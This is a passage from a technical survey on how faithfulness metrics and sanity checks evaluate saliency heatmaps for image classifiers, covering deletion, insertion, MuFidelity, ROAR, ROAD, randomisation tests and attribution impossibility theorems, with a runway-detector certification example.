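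Insertion and deletion can also rank methods differently on real networks. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 0.50. DeepLIFT, which passes the output back through the network's layers, scored 0.28. On deletion, where lower is better, DeepLIFT did better, scoring 0.014 to RISE's 0.044.

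Researchers in Toulouse trust deletion more than insertion. In the Sobol paper, Fel and colleagues argue that the first few steps largely determine both scores. Those steps produce images close to the original for deletion, but almost entirely baseline images for insertion. Novello and colleagues add that insertion favours spread-out heatmaps, which bring in useful secondary information early, and that deletion favours sharp ones. When they varied the grid size of their HSIC method, a finer grid improved the deletion score and a coarser one improved the insertion score. Both groups' methods scored worse than RISE on insertion, so the preference suits them, but the argument is reasonable because an engineer who wants to know what snow on the edge lines would do is asking about an image close to the original.

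The score also depends on when the test stops. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), some studies stop after changing 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. If the toy test stopped after one patch, the two rankings would tie, because both rank the markings first.

For object detectors, *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) replaces the class score with the similarity between the detector's new output and the detection being explained, and keeps the rest of the procedure the same.

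### MuFidelity and infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the patches. A heatmap with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same score as one with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. *MuFidelity*, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura introduced in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), also takes account of the values. It sets a random subset S of k pixels or patches to the baseline, adds up their attributions, and records how far the score falls. After repeating this for many subsets, it computes the correlation between the two quantities:

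MuFidelity = Corr over S, |S| = k, of ( Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with S at its baseline) )

A value of 1 means that the summed attributions predict the falls perfectly, up to a change of scale. Fel reports that k is often 20% of the variables. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) specifies that both the summed attributions and the falls must vary, so the metric is undefined for a heatmap with the same number everywhere.

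*Infidelity* measures the size of the error instead of the correlation. It subtracts a random perturbation m from the image and averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual falls:

Infidelity = E over m of [ ( Σ φᵢmᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − m) ) )² ]

Lower is better. If m removes whole patches from the toy image, it is possible to work out both metrics exactly for every subset size:

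| Patches removed together | MuFidelity, occlusion | MuFidelity, Shapley | Infidelity, occlusion | Infidelity, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

Occlusion scores perfectly when one patch is removed at a time, because that is what it measures. Its score falls as the subsets grow, because it counts the shared 0.4 twice when markings and edges are removed together. The subset size k can therefore determine which method scores highest, so a MuFidelity result reported without k is incomplete.

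The two metrics also differ on how RISE compares with Shapley values. On the toy detector, RISE's values are half the Shapley values plus 0.425. This change does not affect MuFidelity, so RISE and Shapley values score the same. Infidelity compares the raw values, and with two patches removed it is 0.249 for RISE, more than nine times as high as for Shapley values.

### Stability under small changes of the input

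A heatmap that changes completely when a little noise enters the camera is of little use to an investigator. The usual *stability* metric looks for the worst case among inputs z within a small distance δ of the original:

Stability = max over z, ‖x − z‖ ≤ δ, of ‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖

Despite the name, a low value means a stable explanation. Bhatt and colleagues average over the neighbourhood instead of taking the maximum, so a single bad input has less influence.

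Stability doesn't measure whether the heatmap is right. A heatmap that is the same for every image gets a perfect score of zero. The toy detector's gradient map gets 0.4, because fading the markings by 0.1 lowers the gradient for the edges by 0.04. This change is correct, because the edges matter less when the markings are faint. A method that didn't show the change would get a better stability score but be less faithful.

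### MeGe and ReCo

*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020), from the DEEL project, examines another kind of stability, which is how much an explanation changes when the training data changes. The idea comes from learning theory, where an algorithm is stable if leaving out one training example barely affects its predictions. By analogy, if a model has learned a general way to recognise runways, leaving one runway image out of the training set should barely change the explanation for that image.

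Training one model per omitted image would take far too long, so they divide the data into k parts, or folds, and train k models, each without one fold. With five folds, for example, model 1 is trained on folds 2 to 5. For an image in fold 1, they compute the heatmap of model 1, which was trained without the image, and measure its distance from the heatmaps of the four models trained with it. The distance is one minus the absolute value of the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the pixel rankings in two heatmaps.

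Fel and colleagues then sort the distances into two sets, ignoring pairs of models that both misclassified the image. S⁼ contains the distances from pairs in which both models were correct, and S≠ contains those from pairin which only one was.

*Mean generalisability*, or MeGe, uses the first set:

MeGe = 1 / ( 1 + average distance in S⁼ )

It is high when models that are right have similar heatmaps. *Relative consistency*, or ReCo, rests on the principle that one explanation should not account for two contradictory answers. Distances in S≠ should therefore be larger than those in S⁼, and ReCo measures how well a threshold γ can separate them:

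ReCo = max over γ of [ share of distances ≤ γ that belong to S⁼ + share of distances > γ that belong to S≠ − 1 ]

Suppose S⁼ contains distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and S≠ contains 0.25 and 0.6. The average in S⁼ is 0.2, so MeGe is 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83. The best threshold for ReCo is 0.3. Three of the four distances up to 0.3 belong to S⁼, and the only distance above 0.3 belongs to S≠, so ReCo is 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75.

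#### What the experiments found

Fel and colleagues used four datasets: 50 classes of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs), EuroSAT (satellite images), and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and ResNet-18 networks on the others, and applied seven attribution methods.

They first checked whether the metrics respond to damage in the model. Across 175 models, they either added noise to the weights of 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers, or trained with the same shares of wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased. MuFidelity, which they measured on ImageNet, stayed flat. A heatmap can faithfully describe a bad model, so the flat result is not a defect in MuFidelity. It means that fidelity measures something different from the two new metrics.

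On CIFAR-10, the scores for undamaged models were:

| Method | MuFidelity | MeGe | ReCo | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

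Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE lead on fidelity and consistency. On ImageNet, Fel and colleagues preferred RISE, which scored 0.67 on MuFidelity, 0.66 on MeGe and 0.59 on ReCo. But all three methods produce coarse, smooth maps, and two smooth maps of the same object are more likely to correlate than two speckled ones, so part of their lead on MeGe may come from resolution alone. Fel and colleagues point out a similar artefact for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. Both multiply the gradients by the image, which is the same for every model, so the heatmaps look more alike across models than the underlying gradients do.

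The last column of the table covers *1-Lipschitz* networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. ReCo was higher for these networks than for the comparison ResNets with every method except Grad-CAM++, and MeGe showed the same pattern. Both kinds of network were about 78% accurate. The 1-Lipschitz networks were also small, with three convolutional layers, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the architecture. The result is still encouraging for certification, because it suggests that a manufacturer could choose a model partly for the quality of its explanations.

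#### Reading a high or low score

The distance uses an absolute value, so two heatmaps that rank the pixels in exactly opposite orders count as identical. The distance also lies between 0 and 1, so MeGe should never fall below 0.5, yet the published values go down to 0.36. The scores must be scaled some other way, so only comparisons between them are safe.

A larger difficulty is that MeGe and ReCo evaluate a training procedure, whereas an aircraft carries one trained model. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a toolkit of explanation metrics, describe a model that uses only one of two closely correlated features. After retraining, it may use the other. The explanation then changes, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the explanation method is unstable. If some of the five runway detectors relied on grass and the others on markings, faithful heatmaps would disagree, and the low MeGe would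 be a useful warning about the data. If all five relied on grass, MeGe would be high and the fault would go unnoticed.

### Images the model never saw

Deletion, insertion and MuFidelity all depend on the model's output for images with missing pixels. As with the black-box attribution methods, the model's score may fall because the image looks strange, not because the missing pixels mattered.

Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact images fell from about 77% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.5%. The damaged images still held most of the information, so the first network failed mainly because they looked unfamiliar.

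Their metric, *ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain), therefore builds the damage into the training:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the heatmaps.

Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy dropped early, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

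They then applied ROAR to 18 ways of computing heatmaps on three photograph datasets, training five networks for each level of damage. With 90% of pixels removed from ImageNet, the retrained networks had these accuracies:

| Pixels removed according to | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| VarGrad | 10.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 |
| Random choice | 63.5 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 |

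The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random, and worse than an edge-detecting filter that doesn't use the model. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no improvement. On Food 101, a dataset of dishes, removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest left 83.1% accuracy, against 78.4% for the plain gradient and 68.4% for random removal. The two best methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, also average over noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients first and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring stops positive and negative values from cancelling out, but Hooker and colleagues found that squaring without averaging brought only a small gain. They left open why the gain from the two best methods was so much larger.

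#### Judging the data instead of the model

ROAR's retraining creates a new problem because the networks it scores are not the network that produced the heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on another attribution technique, objects that ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

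This objection is serious for certification. Suppose a heatmap correctly reveals that the deployed runway detector relies on grass. ROAR removes the grass from every image and trains a new detector, which learns to use the markings and is just as accurate. The heatmap therefore scores poorly, even though it exposed a fault that an authority would want to know about. A heatmap that wrongly pointed to the markings could score higher. Redundant cues also make ROAR unreliable, as they do occlusion, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

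### ROAD and the shape of the holes

Hooker and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, so that higher accuracy indicated a better heatmap. With 10% of pixels kept, accuracy on ImageNet was 67.6% for the plain gradient, 63.6% for random choice, and 53.4% for VarGrad. VarGrad did worse than random choice here, even though it had clearly won the original test. They concluded that the reverse test distinguishes poorly between methods.

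Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a cause for such contradictions: the holes left by removing pixels can reveal the correct answer. In a task where the model must say whether an object is on the left or right of an image, a good heatmap marks the object, and removing it leaves a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network only has to find the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good heatmap scores poorly.

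To measure this leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the black-and-white masks showing which pixels a heatmap had selected. The network named the right class in almost 80% of cases, compared with 85% for a network that saw full images.

*ROAD* (RemOve And Debias) makes removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each diagonal one. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise to hide the regularity of the result.

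To test whether this helps, they ranked eight attribution methods under different test conditions and computed the rank correlations between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The same, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
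| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two removal orders produced unrelated rankings. With ROAD's filling, the rankings agreed moderately. Retraining the model also made almost no difference, so ROAD skips it, which cut the time to score one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The greater benefit for certification is that ROAD tests the original model rather than a retrained one, which avoids the objection in *GANMEX*.

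*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), which proposes a further repair, notes that the filling works only for images because it relies on neighbouring pixels being alike. Even in images, the filling may preserve a spurious cue, as a blurred baseline can. If the cue is grass, for example, the surrounding grass fills the gap with green.

#### A better score from a blurred heatmap

Blurring a heatmap tends to improve its score under both ROAR and ROAD, a weakness unrelated to leaking masks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023; current version 2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heatmaps before scoring them. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it cannot add information about it and should not systematically improve the score under a sound metric. But it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Some improvements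 were small, and Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear effect.

The likely reason is that a compact hole destroys more of an image than scattered dots, whose content the network can infer from the surroundings. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs at random, without using a model to choose the pixels. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed one solid rectangle. Across attribution methods, a measure of mask smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Song and colleagues recommend reporting smoothness alongside the score, and they don't advise giving up either metric.

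### How far the metrics agree

Without knowing the correct attributions, nobody can show directly that a metric measures fidelity. Tomsett and colleagues therefore checked for reliability, a weaker requirement that any valid psychological test must meet. They treated attribution methods as tests and images as examiners, and asked whether a metric gives consistent results. They examined two kinds of metric on a CIFAR-10 network with 86% accuracy. The first removes pixels in order of importance, as deletion does, starting with either the most or the least important. The second, "faithfulness", changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the attribution, like MuFidelity with k = 1.

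The ranking of attribution methods depended on how the pixels were removed. Gradient × input ranked first when Tomsett and colleagues replaced the most important pixels with the average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the ranking, and an edge filter that ignores the model scored among the best.

They also measured whether a metric ranks the methods consistently from one image to the next, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge filter, and for faithfulness it was as low as 0.04. This matters most for accident investigation, where the investigator has the heatmap of a single landing. A metric may identify the best method on average over 10,000 images, but that average doesn't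 reliably show which method is best for one image.

Correlations between metrics were also weak. Faithfulness and deletion starting from the most important pixel correlated at between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. Deletion starting from the most important pixel and deletion starting from the least important correlated at between 0.11 and 0.77. If these two metrics agreed, the correlations would be negative, because a large fall in the score is good in the first order and bad in the second. They are probably positive because some images lose their score quickly whichever pixels are removed, and both metrics partly measure this.

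All these figures come from one small network. Tomsett and colleagues use them to show that metrics can be unreliable, not to estimate how unreliable metrics are in general. They advise developers to repeat the checks on their own model and data. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adapted two of the checks to other metrics.

More recent work has not produced a standard. In November 2026, disagreement among faithfulness criteria was still the subject of a paper, *Navigating Disagreement*. Even the word has no fixed meaning. Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *xai_evals*, a report on a software toolkit, define faithfulness as the average over features of

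| f(x) − f(x with feature i changed) | · | φᵢ |

This score is a product, not a correlation, so multiplying every attribution by ten also multiplies the score by ten. On the toy detector, with each patch removed in turn, Shapley values score 0.123, occlusion 0.178 and RISE 0.205. RISE scores highest because it adds a constant 0.425 to every patch. For a requirement such as "a faithfulness above 0.2" to be meaningful, an authority would have to specify the formula, the baseline, how many pixels are changed and in what order.

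The Quantus guidelines recommend scoring a random heatmap as a control, which takes little extra work. The control can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. The Sobol paper by Fel and colleagues reports insertion scores for four networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and on three of the networks occlusion scored below the random control. From the scores alone, an engineer can't tell whether occlusion is a poor guide to those three networks or insertion penalises something else about occlusion's heatmaps, such as their sharpness.

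## Evidence that heatmaps can misrepresent the model

A low fidelity score can come from a fault in the heatmap or in the metric, so some researchers have looked for heatmap failures more directly. They have erased what a network had learned and checked whether its heatmaps changed, or searched for tiny changes to an image that greatly change its heatmap. Others have proved limits on what whole families of methods can reveal.

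The failures have three causes, and each needs a different remedy. An algorithm may leave out part of the network, in which case the engineer needs another algorithm. A heatmap may be correct but not show what the engineer wants to know, in which case the engineer has to state the question more precisely and often run the network to answer it. Finally, the network may treat two nearly identical images differently, so that even a correct heatmap changes abruptly, and only changing the network will help.

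### Algorithms that leave out part of the network

#### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some heatmaps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness in an image and uses no neural network. Given a photograph of a runway, an edge detector would outline the runway, and a pilot might well accept the outline as an explanation. The paper therefore proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on the network at all.

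The *model randomisation test* replaces the network's learned weights with random ones in steps, from the layers nearest the output back to the input. After each step, it recomputes the heatmap and compares it with the original. If the heatmap still looks the same once all the weights are random, it can't depend on anything the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues ran the test in 17 steps on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and also used smaller networks trained on Fashion MNIST and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

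The *data randomisation test* shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. This network can only memorise the labels, so it gets more than 95% of the training images right but does no better than chance on new ones. If a network trained on medical scans with shuffled diagnoses has the same heatmaps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the heatmaps explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

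| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered regions |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs changed early, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided Backprop | Barely changed | Changed, but still covered most of the digit |

Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which gives sharp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies these pictures by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods' pictures barely changed when the model had random weights, and Guided Backprop's were among the closest to an edge detector's output.

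In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later found a bug in the code for this experiment that kept the Guided Backprop heatmaps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own version, the heatmaps changed when they randomised the early layers but not when they randomised the last layer.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's top layers, the rank correlation between the original and new Integrated Gradients heatmaps fell to zero almost immediately if they kept the signs. When they ignored the signs, the correlation stayed high, and the shape of a bird remained visible even after they had randomised several blocks of the network. Integrated Gradients multiplies a gradient by the image, so the image remains visible in the heatmap even when the gradient is meaningless. The effect is strongest for images that are mostly black, such as MNIST digits.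 An engineer who looked only at the heatmaps could mistake a network that had memorised random labels for a working one.

Both tests also suit models that return boxes, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to pre-trained detectors.

#### How the later layers drop out

Randomising the last layer should matter a great deal, because that layer produces the answer. Sixt and colleagues worked out why some heatmaps don't register the change. They studied eight methods that pass a relevance score back from the output to the pixels, layer by layer, under rules of their own instead of the usual rules for gradients. The eight include Guided Backprop, DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). Only DeepLIFT passed their tests. For several of the others, the argument goes as follows:

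1. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it. Under a widely used rule, called z⁺, a feeding neuron's share is proportional to its positive contribution, and negative contributions count as zero.
2. The shares for one layer form a matrix Z with no negative entries.
3. To get from the output to the pixels, the method multiplies the starting relevance v by the matrices of all the layers, so the heatmap is Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ v.
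4. A matrix with no negative entries can only produce mixtures of its own columns. The possible results lie between those columns, and each further layer narrows the range.
5. After enough layers, a single direction c remains. The product of the matrices is then C = cγᵀ, where γ is a fixed list of weights, so Cv = (γᵀv)c for every v.

γᵀv is a single number, so the starting relevance, which specifies the class the engineer asked about, can change only the overall scale of the heatmap. Normalising the heatmap for display removes that scale.

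A two-neuron example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose every layer has a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7). The explanation for class A starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and the explanation for class B starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 2 | (0.480, 0.520) | (0.390, 0.610) |
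| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) |

Each layer removes 70% of the remaining difference. After five layers, two explanations that began as opposites are practically the same.

Negative matrix entries can prevent explanations from converging. A matrix with rows (0.7, −0.7) and (0.7, 0.7) keeps two perpendicular explanations at right angles however many times one applies it. Ordinary gradients have negative entries, and DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing from DeepLIFT, it failed like the other methods, which is good evidence that they had found the cause of the failures. The proof doesn't cover every method, though. Guided Backprop fails for a related but different reason, and the argument for PatternAttribution is partly empirical.

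Measurements on 200 images per network fit the theory. Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a structural similarity index (SSIM) that equals 1 for identical images. The failing methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, a common version of LRP gave almost indistinguishable heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Such a method would not help an accident investigator find out why a network had reported a taxiway instead of a runway, because the heatmaps for the two answers would be nearly identical.

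Attempts to fix the problem have only partly succeeded. One version of LRP uses a different rule for the final layers. On VGG-16, its heatmaps changed when the weights were randomized, but mostly by becoming brighter or darker in places. On ResNet-50, the problem remained. Other versions subtract the heatmap of the competing classes, which makes the result more specific to a class but does not stop the convergence.

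Gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and the black-box methods don't have this fault, because they either use the true gradient or only run the network. The methods that fail may still be useful. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that their heatmaps represent the input information that the network uses, not a score for each input, and notes that they have helped detect spurious correlations. If so, a heatmap might show that the network picks up the texture of grass, but not that the grass counted towards "runway".

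#### What a randomisation test can decide

A sound method can also produce the same heatmap after the network's weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing except the digit. A network with random weights may still respond to the strokes, so its heatmap marks the digit, as does the correct heatmap for the trained network. The method then appears to fail the randomization test.

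Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct heatmap had to look different. In one, each image contained a digit and either a rectangle or a circle. They trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit, and both reached 99% accuracy. In another task, each image combined photographs of two kinds of object, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind (here, the espresso) determined the label. Guided Backprop marked the right object each time, and its heatmaps for untrained networks looked different. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that these tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backprop.

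Their evidence consists of example heatmaps and is compatible with the matrix argument. The networks they compared differed in their early layers, which do affect Guided Backprop's heatmaps. A method can pass that test but fail the harder one used by Sixt and colleagues, who either randomised only the last layers or kept the network unchanged and explained a different class.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes two weaknesses in the randomisation test that could explain why its results conflict with those of an occlusion test. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did badly when the weights were random, but they beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in the occlusion test, which replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of an image with blurred copies.

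One problem with the test is that it rewards noise. It treats low similarity between two heatmaps as a good result and measures similarity with SSIM, which depends on their covariance. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, so a method that returned random specks would get one of the best possible scores although its heatmaps contained no information. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so they score better on this test than they should.

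The other weakness is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the early layers and g is the randomised ones. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the output can't depend on that patch whatever g is, so a faithful heatmap must leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from φ also tend to stay dominant. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for this. If one group of signals is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights. In networks such as ResNet-34, connections that skip a layer also carry signals around the random weights, and the class scores before and after randomisation remained clearly correlated.

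Five of the six researchers had helped to introduce LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on who makes it. They accept that an explanation should change when the model does, but advise using the test only to decide whether a heatmap responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass. They also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who showed that Integrated Gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. The cat and spaniel heatmaps are harder to defend, because that network had kept all its weights, and shared early layers would make the heatmaps similar but hardly identical.

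Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. Efficient MPRT avoids similarity measures. It randomises the whole network and calculates how much more disordered the heatmap becomes:

score = ( H(random) − H(original) ) / H(original)

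H is the entropy of the heatmap's values, and it is high when the values are spread over many levels. If H rises from 3.0 to 3.6, the score is 0.2.

Smoothing made the gradient methods look worse, as Binder and colleagues would have predicted. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this noise seems to explain only a small part of the gap. Under Efficient MPRT, none of ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. A manufacturer can therefore use randomisation to reject a method for a particular network, but passing the test is only weak evidence in a method's favour.

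### Questions that an attribution does not answer

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values take the whole network into account, but they can mislead even when their numbers are exactly right. The toy detector's edge lines got an attribution of 0.2, although snow on them would lower the score by 0.4. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such misreadings are a general risk with methods that are both complete and linear.

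Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its output on the baseline, or minus its average output over the baselines if there are several. A method is *linear* if, when features don't interact, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), it gives feature j the same attribution as it would for fⱼ alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, satisfy both conditions.

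#### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an engineer wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a little from its present value, by at most δ. There are two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. The engineer looks at the attribution and chooses. *Sensitivity* is the probability of choosing the second hypothesis when it is true, and *specificity* is the probability of keeping the first when that is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method and any rule for reading the attributions,

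specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The theorem requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the range ±δ, as a black image usually does, and a class of models flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

The idea of the proof is visible with a single input. Suppose a detector's score depends only on the brightness of the runway markings, which is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Here are two possible detectors:

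| Brightness | Score of detector A | Score of detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 (image) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With one input, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for both detectors. If fresh paint raised the brightness to 0.9, A's score would rise to 0.8 and B's would fall to 0.6, but nobody could tell from the 0.3 which detector was in the aircraft. Conversely, a detector with the same scores as A for brightness from 0.7 to 0.9, but a score of 0.9 at the baseline, would get an attribution of −0.2.

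With more inputs, the same argument applies to models that depend on only one of them. Linearity reduces the problem to that input, and completeness again fixes its attribution. Changing the function outside the range ±δ can then produce any attribution without affecting the behaviour inside the range, so every attribution is compatible with every local behaviour.

The same reasoning applies to an attribution of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that treated near-zero Shapley values as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but the theorem shows that the values alone could not support it.

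#### How often this happens in practice

A worst case might never occur in a real network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. They proved that for simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five made up of tables, such as credit applications, and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved individual features by up to 10% of their range and recorded the networks' outputs. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and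 LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images every method was close to guessing.

The image result is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it sounds, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature, and a single pixel rarely matters much to a classifier. Engineers usually ask about regions, such as the grass beside a runway, which the experiment didn't test.

#### What the theorem leaves open

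If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient is reliable for questions about small enough changes. The theorem also doesn't cover incomplete methods such as occlusion, but that doesn't mean they work.

The most useful exception is a precisely defined question that an engineer can put to the network directly. Suppose the output can't change by more than L times the change in the input, that ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and that n is the number of runs at random points within the range. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a simple test then raises no false alarms and has

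sensitivity = 1 − ( 1 − 2ε/(Lδ) )ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The 1-Lipschitz networks that DEEL has studied satisfy L = 1. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, the same test needs about 20,000 runs, more than twice as many as RISE uses for a whole heatmap. A narrower question needs fewer runs. For example, replacing the grass with sand in one image takes only one.

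According to a later theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The core proof is four lines long and has passed a check in the proof assistant Lean. The contradiction arises because equally good models may rely on different features. For example, if one runway detector relies more on the markings and another, equally accurate, relies more on the edge lines, a ranking that puts the two features in the same order for both detectors must be wrong about one of them. This matters to a manufacturer who retrains a detector and expects the old explanations to hold, but it matters less for a heatmap of one fixed network, which doesn't have to match the heatmap of any other network.

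Sarpong and Commey see attribution failures in general as cases where a method is used to answer a question it was not designed for, often because somebody left a choice unstated, such as the baseline. This account fits Shapley values well, including the counterexamples in which they assign importance to irrelevant features. It fits Guided Backprop less well, since its heatmap would still not reflect the last layer even if its rule were stated.

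### Networks whose heatmaps jump

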